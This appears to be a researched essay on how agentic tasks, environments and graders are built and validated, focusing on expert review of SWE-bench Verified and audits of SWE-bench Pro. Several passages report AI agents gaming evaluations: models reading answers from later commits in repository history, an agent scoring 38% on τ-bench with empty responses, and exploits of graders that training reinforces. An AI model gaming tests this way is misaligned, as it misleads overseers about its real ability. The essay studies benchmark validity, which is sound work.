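# Expert task design and human validation as the scarce input in agentic environments

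## What an agentic task is made of and why expert labour might be its scarce part

An AI agent is a language model that does a job by using tools. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through a website, looks at what happened, and picks the next step. To measure an agent's ability, researchers give it a task inside an agentic environment, a sealed-off computer or simulated application with fixed rules about what the agent may do, and a grader scores the result. AI labs use the same kind of package, made up of a task, an environment and a grader, to train their models. Evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or a university group, build these packages to measure models, while companies called task vendors sell tasks to labs, mainly for training. The labs also make their own.

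One view is that the expert labour behind a good task is harder to supply than the software, and that labs and vendors would struggle to reproduce that labour in bulk. If so, an evaluator who publishes a set of tasks may be giving labs something they could not readily get elsewhere.

### The parts of a task

An example adapted from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* shows the parts of an agentic task. A web application has a bug that logs in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The environment is a container with a command line and the application's code from before the fix. The instruction is a short description of the bug and a request to fix it. The grader is a set of tests, some of which try to log in with an empty password and fail on the old code, while others check that ordinary logins still work. The reference solution is a known correct fix.

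On disk, an agentic task is a folder. The *Overview* in the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, lists the folder's contents as an instruction file, a directory that defines the environment, a solution script and a test script. After the agent stops, the test script runs and writes a number, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The tests usually stay hidden from the agent, because an agent that can read them can write code that passes them and does little else. Hiding them takes some care. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They mention models that found the answer in later commits left in the repository's history, which is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the work.

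METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a real set of tasks built this way. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt issues from public code repositories, then checked its code with the tests a human developer had written for the original fix. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, also uses GitHub issues.

### From test to training

To use the login task as a test, an evaluator starts a fresh copy of the environment, gives the model the instruction, lets it work and records the score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks, with several attempts at each, to get a pass rate.

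Training begins with the same steps, but the scores then go to an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Barber and Denain describe how GRPO, one such algorithm, compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the login bug eight times and succeeds twice, for an average score of 0.25. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the algorithm credits each attempt with its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The update makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

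The same task can be used for evaluation or training with very little extra engineering. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* shows a training script of a few lines that takes a folder of Harbor tasks and uses the test script's number as the reward. rLLM, an open-source training framework with more than 60 built-in benchmarks, uses the same agent code for evaluation and training. Labs can also train a model to imitate only the successful attempts. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

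### What the experts do

Somebody has to choose the login bug from thousands of others, or invent it. This takes a sense of what people in the field do and where current models fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees rated domain knowledge and prompting skill above machine-learning expertise for this work. Where no simple test exists, the expert also writes the criteria for success. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of the vendors by the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of slide decks, for which a vendor might hire consultants or designers to write the grading rubric.

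Calibrating a task's difficulty for measurement often means timing skilled people on it, so that a pass means something like the model can do what takes an engineer four hours. For training, the useful number is how often the current model succeeds, which a lab gets by running the model.

A task must also be solvable, meaning that a competent person given only what the agent gets could produce an answer that the grader accepts. Software can do part of this check. Harbor's *Task Structure* describes an "Oracle agent" that runs the reference solution to see whether it passes. For one subset of *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 1,530 tasks taken from real command-line work, human annotators built each container, ran the reference solution step by step and repaired the environment where necessary.

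Running the reference solution can miss flaws, however, because its author may know what the tests look for. Anthropic's guide describes an example found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A task can ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script in one particular place. A reference solution that saves it there will pass, but an agent that follows the instructions faithfully may not. To catch this, someone has to approach the task without knowing the answer. Anthropic's standard is that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and should be able to pass the task themselves. METR's staff read every issue in their repository set and judged that none required private knowledge. This is a lighter check than a fresh attempt, but it still requires people who understand the code.

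### Why a score of zero is ambiguous

All this matters most for tasks that no model solves. Evaluators value them because they leave room to measure future models, but a task can also go unsolved because it is broken.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, who went through the production records of the benchmark's third version. Of 639 scored tasks, 125 had no honest pass, meaning no pass by an agent that was simply trying to do the task. The researchers sorted them:

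| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passed, no disqualifying fault found | 78 |
| Reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by exploiting the grader | 4 |
| Evidence too thin to certify that a solution exists | 21 |

Two of the tasks score 0% on a leaderboard for different reasons. On one, agents failed 33 times, with a median of about 275,000 output tokens per failed attempt, though the reference solution worked. On the other, infrastructure faults ended all 18 attempts before any real work began.

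So more than a third of the apparently hard tasks lacked the evidence to count as hard. I would not treat the 78 as a reliable count of hard tasks, because the screen does not test whether the instruction is clear, so a task with the file-path flaw could pass it, and 53 of the 78 rest on a single recorded run of the reference solution. Some of the 21 uncertified tasks may also be good.

Anthropic's guide is more pessimistic. It says that when frontier models fail every one of many attempts (100, for example), the task is most often broken. The two sources may differ because they concern different kinds of tasks. Anthropic is advising product teams, whose tasks a good agent can usually do, whereas contributors to Terminal-Bench were looking for tasks that agents could not do.

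The submitted tasks that Terminal-Bench reviewers rejected as ambiguous had an average pass rate of 0.17, and those they rejected as broken or erratic averaged 0.18. A sound but difficult task might have a similar pass rate, so the reviewers could not have identified the bad tasks from pass rates alone. A language model assigned the reasons for rejection from the review threads, so the categories are rough.

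Faulty tasks can also inflate a score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question) from outcome validity (the grader's verdict matches real success). Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, because some requests were impossible by design and the grader counted doing nothing as handling them correctly.

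Anthropic's guide gives an example of how much one careful person can change a benchmark score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". A researcher found this and other faults in the tasks and grading. Repairing them and using a less restrictive agent program raised the score to 95%.

### Two claims, and two meanings of "scarce"

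The view that expert labour is the scarce input contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that evaluators distinctively contribute this labour rather than software infrastructure. The second is that labs and vendors cannot easily replicate the labour at scale.

For tasks in a terminal or a code repository, the point about software looks right. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues (2025) offer a ready-made stack that trains a model on any set of checkable terminal tasks from a single launch script, and Anthropic tells teams to choose a framework quickly and focus on the tasks. The point is weaker for office work, where the environment may be a replica of Slack or Salesforce and engineering it is a serious cost. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about many buggy, useless replicas.

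I would question the word "distinctively", because vendors hire experts too. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the vendor Mercor claims 2.5 million expert hours in a single quarter. This is a seller's own figure on an investor's website, but even a fraction of it would be a great deal of labour. Many hours of expert work don't guarantee careful work, though. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning at Google's Gemini, says labs' frustrations with vendors include a lack of domain experts and a failure to read the transcripts of attempts. If evaluators have an edge, it may come more from that sort of checking than from access to experts.

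Replication depends heavily on whether "scarce" means expensive or unobtainable. If good tasks are expensive, a lab with enough money can get as many as it wants. If they are unobtainable, extra money does not produce more of them at the same quality, or not soon enough to matter. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives figures for the first case. A billion dollars, which it suggests a large lab might reasonably spend, buys a million environments at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest something in between. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder told them. The difficulty is managing them and controlling quality as the numbers grow, which slows a lab down without stopping it.

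Measurement and training also need different things from a task. An evaluator can manage with a few hundred tasks but must be able to defend each one and keep them all out of the models' training data. A lab training a model needs far more but can tolerate some faulty ones. An unsolvable task in a benchmark lowers the highest possible score and may be mistaken for a limit of the model, while in training it wastes computing power and teaches the model nothing. An exploitable grader does more harm in training because the algorithm reinforces the exploit, and Barber and Denain's interviewees accordingly put resistance to reward hacking at the top of their list. Expert labour could therefore be scarce for measurement but fairly plentiful for training.

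### What hangs on the answer

Whether publishing tasks speeds up the labs depends on whether they are short of expert labour for training. If they are, a public suite of well-checked tasks may supply a training input they lacked. If they can buy or automate that labour, the suite saves them some money but little time.

A few hundred public tasks would add little to the quantities in Redwood's arithmetic, which is a reason to doubt that they would have a large effect. A participant in the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* recalls the argument that a benchmark can cover enough of a domain to measure an ability but too little to train it. According to Redwood's essay, better environments already account for part of the recent pace of progress, so further improvement would sustain the trend more than break it. But a lab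 that never trains on a public suite can still benefit by copying its design and using it as a target. If labs do train on the suite, the evaluator can no longer rely on it to measure ability, even if the labs gain little.

Prices are the most obvious evidence of whether expert labour is scarce, but a high price can reflect eager buyers as well as short supply. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should pay well for tasks simply because they spend so much on computing power to train on each one (Mechanize sells such tasks). Prices that kept rising while output stayed flat would be better evidence of scarcity than a high price alone.

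Hours of skilled work per task would be more informative, particularly if split between writing, timing and checking, but they are harder to find. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues report that agent runs cost $105,933, about $166 per scored task, but give no comparable figure for the people who wrote and reviewed 1,081 submissions.

If well-funded teams with expert reviewers still release many broken tasks, money does not reliably buy sound ones, which would support the stronger meaning of "scarce". If those teams were evaluators, it would also weaken the idea that evaluators have the skill to make sound tasks and others lack it.

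The most telling evidence would be whether training on cheaper tasks improves a model's performance on separate, carefully validated tasks as much as training on expert-made ones does. Programs can harvest these cheaper tasks from existing code, or models can write and check them. Redwood's 2025 essay argued that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and predicted that their help would grow gradually. If the cheaper tasks now train models about as well, labs do not need the evaluators' labour for training, even if trustworthy measurement still takes a lot of it.

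## SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 developers screened existing tasks

A program collected the original SWE-bench tasks from existing code. A year later, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check those tasks and discarded more than two-thirds of the ones they reviewed. OpenAI also published the instructions it gave the developers and the labels they assigned, which show in unusual detail what expert checking involves.

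### How a pull request became a task

On GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code, bug reports and feature requests are called issues. To resolve one, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers discuss and may merge. Careful developers include new tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that a merged pull request that resolves an issue and includes new tests already has every part of a task. The issue can serve as the instruction, the code before the fix as the environment, the fix as the reference solution and the new tests as the grader.

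To build the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A program kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. It then ran the new tests before and after applying each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, or about one pull request in 40. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that the process needed "almost no human intervention" and would work on any Python project on GitHub.

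As in the login example, each attempt must pass two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, while the pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix.

Open-source developers had already diagnosed each bug, fixed it and tested the fix, so the tasks were realistic and took little extra work to create. But they wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and had no reason to ask whether the tests would accept different ones. The issue is also often only the start of a conversation, and the agent doesn't see the rest.

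The automatic filter could not catch a mismatch between the issue description and the tests, because a pull request's fix passes its own tests either way. The Terminal-Bench task with the unstated file path had the same weakness.

### A task that was nearly impossible to pass

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In task scikit-learn-14520, a user noticed that `TfidfVectorizer`, which turns documents into numerical word weights, accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it. The user linked to the relevant lines of code and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?"

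An agent given only this text must first decide whether the behaviour is a bug. If it is, the natural fix is to make the setting work, but the maintainers chose to phase it out instead. Their test calls the tool with `copy=True` and passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning that the parameter is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. The warning must match a message that the maintainers settled on while discussing the pull request and that appears nowhere in the issue.

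An agent that made `copy` work would fail, and so would one that guessed that the maintainers wanted a deprecation warning but worded it differently.

The SWE-bench team seems to have known about this type of test. In May 2024, a user asked on the SWE-bench issue tracker why the team had removed tasks that check error messages from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version of the benchmark. A program can find tests that compare messages, but it takes more judgement to decide whether a competent developer could have inferred what a test requires.

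OpenAI also found tasks with issue descriptions too vague to act on, and tasks whose environments were so hard to set up that the tests could fail whatever the agent did. Reading the tasks would not fix the setup problem, so OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a new testing program that runs each task in a container. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists only 484 of the final 500 tasks as validated on Epoch's own infrastructure.

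### Screening 1,699 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to measure how well models can work on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities. Unsolvable tasks make a model look less capable than it is, so a safety test that includes them can understate the risk.

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand, carefully enough to be confident in the answers. They used these to test applicants and gave each one detailed feedback. The 93 developers who took part all had experience in Python, though not necessarily in the projects, and had time to learn each codebase. OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and had three developers review each one separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer.

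OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the review process. Annotators first opened the original pull request and looked over the relevant code. They then judged the issue from its main text alone, without the discussion below it or any external links. Next, they studied the reference solution and the new tests, and judged whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. For each judgement, they gave a label from 0 to 3 and a written explanation of at least 100 characters.

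| Label | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a successful solution needs | Accept all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

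The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as the example of a task that scores 2 for its issue and 3 for its tests. Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take, flagged any other serious problem and rated their own confidence.

OpenAI then kept the most severe of the three labels on each question. It discarded a task if the label it kept for either question was 2 or 3, so one annotator's objection was enough to remove a task. It also discarded tasks if the reviews had found another major problem.

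Annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3%. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4%, at least 31.1% of tasks must have been flagged for both faults, or about four in five of the underspecified ones. We would expect this overlap if both labels often reflect the same mismatch, where the tests require something the issue doesn't mention.

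About 539 tasks passed the screening. OpenAI included as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

The instructions cover the opposite error, in which the tests accept a wrong solution, in less detail. The main question about the tests comes under the heading "False Negatives", and an annotator who noticed that a test was easy to game could report it only in the catch-all question about other issues. This emphasis made sense for OpenAI, which was worried about underestimating its models. A lab that wanted the same tasks for training would have reason to focus more on tests that accept wrong solutions.

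### Sounder tasks or easier ones

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench tasks with the best open-source scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and prompts. It solved 33.2% of the 500 screened tasks.

Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could complete 77.8% of the original tasks in less than an hour, compared with more than 90% of the screened tasks. OpenAI therefore had to check whether the score had doubled only because screening had removed longer tasks.

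OpenAI compared pass rates within each band of estimated time to check whether scores rose only because the benchmark had a larger share of quick tasks. If an agent solves 30% of quick tasks and 10% of slow ones, a larger share of quick tasks will raise its overall score without changing either rate. OpenAI found this pattern in SWE-bench Lite. In SWE-bench Verified, pass rates rose within the bands, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks from all of them. The rise was clearest in the two quickest bands, which hold most of the tasks. Only 45 of the 500 tasks have estimates above an hour, and OpenAI ran each scaffold just once, so there is little evidence about the slowest tasks.

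The comparison is good evidence that the gain did not come only from shorter tasks, but weaker evidence that the removed tasks were impossible. When an issue was too vague to solve, annotators were instructed to base their time estimate on a clarified version, so a vague task and a clear one can end up in the same band. Removing the vague one will raise that band's pass rate whether the task was impossible or merely hard to interpret.

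The two scores allow a rough check on whether the filtering removed solvable tasks. If every removed task had been impossible, GPT-4o's 16% would all have come from the 31.7% of tasks that survived, and it would have scored about 50% on those. It scored 33.2%, so it must have solved roughly 8% of the tasks that OpenAI removed. Some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses or fixes the model remembered from training, but the estimate is consistent with OpenAI's description of the filtering as probably overzealous.

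The time bands are also estimates. Annotators judged how long a fix would take after they had seen it, and nobody in the campaign had to solve a task. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that when METR had engineers attempt four tasks from the band under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the engineers may not have known the code, whereas the estimates assume a few hours of familiarisation.

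### What one objection can and cannot catch

Keeping the worst of the three annotators' labels removes flawed tasks but also discards some sound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time and catches a flawed task 70% of the time. A sound task survives only if all three annotators leave it alone, with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so about 27% of sound tasks are lost. A flawed task survives only if all three miss the flaw, with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%.

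| Rule for removing a task | Sound tasks lost | Flawed tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, who flags it | 10% | 30% |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Any one of three flags it | 27.1% | 2.7% |

The last rule is the best of these for a benchmark, provided there are tasks to spare. OpenAI needed only 500 tasks and had 1,699, so it could discard some good ones. The same rule would be much more costly for someone who had paid experts to write each task from scratch.

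The 2.7% figure depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently, but they may not have. All three had looked at the original pull request before they judged the issue, and knowing the solution could make a vague issue seem clear to all three.

Suppose one flaw in five is invisible to any reader in that position, and each annotator catches 87.5% of the others. Each annotator still catches 70% of all flaws, but about 20% of flawed tasks pass screening instead of 2.7%. If half of the original pool was flawed, and annotators flag sound tasks at the same rate as before, the share of flawed tasks in the finished benchmark rises from under 4% to about 22%. Adding a fourth or fifth reviewer who works the same way would hardly reduce that share.

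In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a 2026 podcast interview, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that the three reviews were necessary and that "maybe we should have done more". Her colleague Olivia Watkins made a point that seems more important, that a bad test is much easier to spot beside a capable agent's best attempt than in the abstract. The agents of 2024 solved too few tasks to provide many such attempts. By 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and the flawed tests found by a later audit.

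The annotators also disagreed a lot. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports their agreement, calculated from OpenAI's published labels, as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.24 for the issue descriptions (0.21 in another passage) and 0.41 for the tests, both below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels.

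Low agreement is compatible with a fairly clean final set. Three annotators with the illustrative error rates above, making independent mistakes on a pool in which half of the tasks are flawed, would have an alpha of about 0.38 and would flag 62% of the tasks between them. The real figures for the tests were 0.41 and 61.1%. Other error rates would fit about as well, so the match doesn't show how accurate the annotators were, but 61.1% may overstate how many tasks had unfair tests.

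### Who did the work

Academics at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench, and OpenAI organised and paid for the validation. Two of the academics, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, are listed among the 16 authors on OpenAI's announcement, and the SWE-bench website describes the new version as a collaboration. But OpenAI wrote the instructions and hired and trained the annotators. On this evidence, AI labs as well as evaluators supply careful human validation.

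However, a researcher at METR, an evaluation organization, may have been the first to point out many of the faults. OpenAI thanks Tao Lin, "who initially pointed out many of these issues", without giving an affiliation. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a Tao Roa Lin at METR who was at Redwood Research from 2020 to 2022. *RE-Bench*, a METR report from about the same time as the campaign, also lists a Tao Lin as second author. He is probably the person OpenAI meant, but the name is common enough that dblp distinguishes at least six others who share it. If he is, OpenAI paid for the thousands of reviews needed to remove faults that someone at an outside evaluator had noticed.

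As expert reviewers, the developers read tasks that other people had made and decided whether to keep them. They did not invent tasks, write tests or repair the faulty ones.

### What it cost

OpenAI did not report the hours or cost of the screening in its announcement, though Glaese told Latent Space that it was hard to overstate the effort. The only published figure is an outside estimate by Oliva and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, that the labelling took about 2,265 engineer-hours. That is about 27 minutes for each of the 5,097 reviews, or about 24 hours (three working days) for each of the 93 developers. The time OpenAI's own staff spent would be extra, and so might the time annotators needed to learn each codebase, which in Oliva and colleagues' experience could be two hours per project.

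They also estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks by hand costs around $100,000. At that rate, OpenAI's 1,699 tasks would have cost about $170,000, or $340 for each of the 500 it kept. Both numbers are rough, but even several times that total would be a small sum for a lab. The $340 is also well under the $1,000 per environment in the cheaper of Redwood's two scenarios, although it covers only checking tasks that other people had already written.

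It is less clear whether a different team could repeat the exercise, because Oliva and colleagues tried and gave up. Seven software-engineering researchers spent seven weeks and about 882 person-hours applying OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection, with two people on each task. Their weekly agreement never reached the 0.67 threshold, and their agreement on the tests fell to zero in one week. They agreed most about tests in a project they had already discussed in depth, and least in one where they lacked the background to judge. All seven reported burnout. Oliva and colleagues concluded that such labelling is impractical at scale without people who actively contribute to each project.

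This conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about as poorly, and their labels still produced a benchmark that the industry relied on for more than a year. The experience of seven researchers with deadlines is also a poor guide to what a lab can do with a hundred hired developers. The paper also offers an automated alternative, which gives its authors some reason to stress how bad the manual work was. The finding about familiar projects is more persuasive. It suggests that labs can easily hire skilled programmers for this job, but not people who know the particular codebase.

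Their alternative, SPICE, has language models apply the same rubric three times and take a majority vote, for $5.10 per 1,000 tasks. It matched the majority view of OpenAI's annotators on 87.3% of issue descriptions but only 68.5% of tests. Team members who reviewed a sample of its labels by hand accepted 93.5% of the issue labels and 60% of the test labels. SPICE was thus weaker on tests, where OpenAI's annotators had found most of the faults. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so a current one might do better.

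## The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. Another team checked every fault they reported.

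### What the first screening missed

OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour the issue didn't mention. The other seven (5.1%) had assorted faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. A user complains that pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python classes, ignores type hints, and asks to see `a : String` in the output. The maintainers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which their new tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention this function. An agent that corrects the diagrams without adding it fails, because the test file crashes on the import before any test runs.

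The tests in sympy-18199 are too wide because they cover three issues, while the task's instruction includes only one. The maintainers fixed all three in the same pull request. The included issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. OpenAI found that models often fixed this issue but failed the tests for the other two.

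Anyone who compares these issues with their tests can see the mismatch, and OpenAI's 2024 instructions asked annotators to make that comparison. One bad label was enough to discard a task, so all three annotators must have passed each of the 82 tasks, which are 16.4% of the full 500. In the earlier illustration, under 4% of the finished benchmark would be flawed if annotators made mistakes independently, and about 22% if they shared blind spots. The audit's 16.4% fits shared blind spots much better, although the 2026 engineers may also have applied a stricter standard.

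The 16.4% is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but it is still well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI in 2025. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions could solve, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6%, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. OpenAI examined a larger pool and found a higher rate, 59% against 35%. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, so the gap may be due more to the number of people who read each task than to a laxer standard.

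### Why flaws matter more as models improve

In 2024, models also failed most of the sound tasks, so the broken ones did not stand out. Suppose 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are broken and no model solves them. The table shows how a model's failures change as it gets better at the other 90.

| Share of sound tasks the model fails | Unsolved tasks | Broken share of the unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
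| 90% | 91 | 11% |
| 50% | 55 | 18% |
| 10% | 19 | 53% |
| 1% | about 11 | 92% |

If a share b of the tasks is broken and a model fails all of those plus a share f of the sound ones, broken tasks make up b / (b + f(1 − b)) of its failures. As models improve, f falls, and the same broken tasks go from a small share of the failures to most of them.

The 82 tasks also cap the score. A model that solved every other task in SWE-bench Verified but none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score when OpenAI published its audit.

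In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give real figures for the same effect. They used two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to compare every issue in SWE-bench Verified with its tests. They flagged a task as overspecified if both models classified its tests as rejecting some reasonable fix, which was the case for 117 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the 30 best public submissions solve, and 85% of the tasks that none of those submissions solves. On average, these submissions solve 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones. These averages imply that the flagged 23% of tasks account for about 64% of the failures.

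To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the test requirements that the issues didn't state, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of those are probably wrong, since looser tests can also let wrong patches through. But when the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and the difference is large enough to show that many good patches had failed.

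### Passing a broken task from memory

Some models were passing broken tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't mention that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a web framework, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

This contamination was widespread. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

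A model that remembers the original fix has an advantage on narrow tests because it knows which name the test requires. Contamination also makes broken tasks harder to find, because a pass no longer shows that the task can be solved from the instruction alone. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found contamination to be rarer and milder. Its announcement didn't mention a similar review of whether SWE-bench Pro's tests were fair.

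### The second benchmark had more human work in it

Scale AI, a company that sells data and expert labour to AI labs, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scale's staff rewrote each issue and added missing information from the original discussion and code changes. The developers who screened issues in 2024 could only keep or reject them.

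They also wrote a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, the requirements are supposed to state it. A separate section gives any function or class names the tests expect, which should prevent the fault in pylint-4551. Software engineers built the containers by hand, and a program ran the reference solution several times to catch tests that gave inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

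With a limited budget per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when it had the requirements and expected names that people had added, and 8.4% when it had only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 22.7% to 8.2%. About two-thirds of GPT-5's successes depended on these additions because the raw material was so incomplete.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI carried out a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways.

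In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, running tests and studying how earlier attempts had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgment. In this review, 200 tasks were found to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five trained engineers formed a view of each task from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any of the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

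The two reviews agreed less on what was wrong. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the types of fault that the agents reported. The largest difference concerned tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task in which the instruction specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two. Scale's written requirements were meant to get this kind of detail right.

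OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The estimate counts only broken tasks that the filter flagged. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed again, and if one in ten of them were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find fault. The Decoder reports that in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's coding agent had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But people without that interest reached similar figures. An independent programmer who audited the whole public set judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That count excludes tasks with weak tests, and the same exclusion lowers OpenAI's two figures to about 23% and 25%. Aggarwal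 and Hu's pair of models flagged 35% of the public tasks as overspecified, though Aggarwal and Hu could measure the models' false-positive rate only on SWE-bench Verified.

### Scale rebuilds its benchmark

Scale responded by repairing the public tasks with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) reviewed all 731 tasks, including the 445 that OpenAI's filter had passed. They changed 391 and discarded 89.

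| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together these 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them are broken. Nearly half needed changes only to the grading setup, such as running the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions or tests, total 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is very close to OpenAI's estimate, though the match is partly coincidence. Many of the 119 repairs were short clarifications that a good agent might not have needed. Dan and colleagues also don't report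 how many of the 286 tasks OpenAI flagged are among their 480. At least 194 of the 480 must be among the 445 that OpenAI's filter passed, although some or all of these may have had only grading faults.

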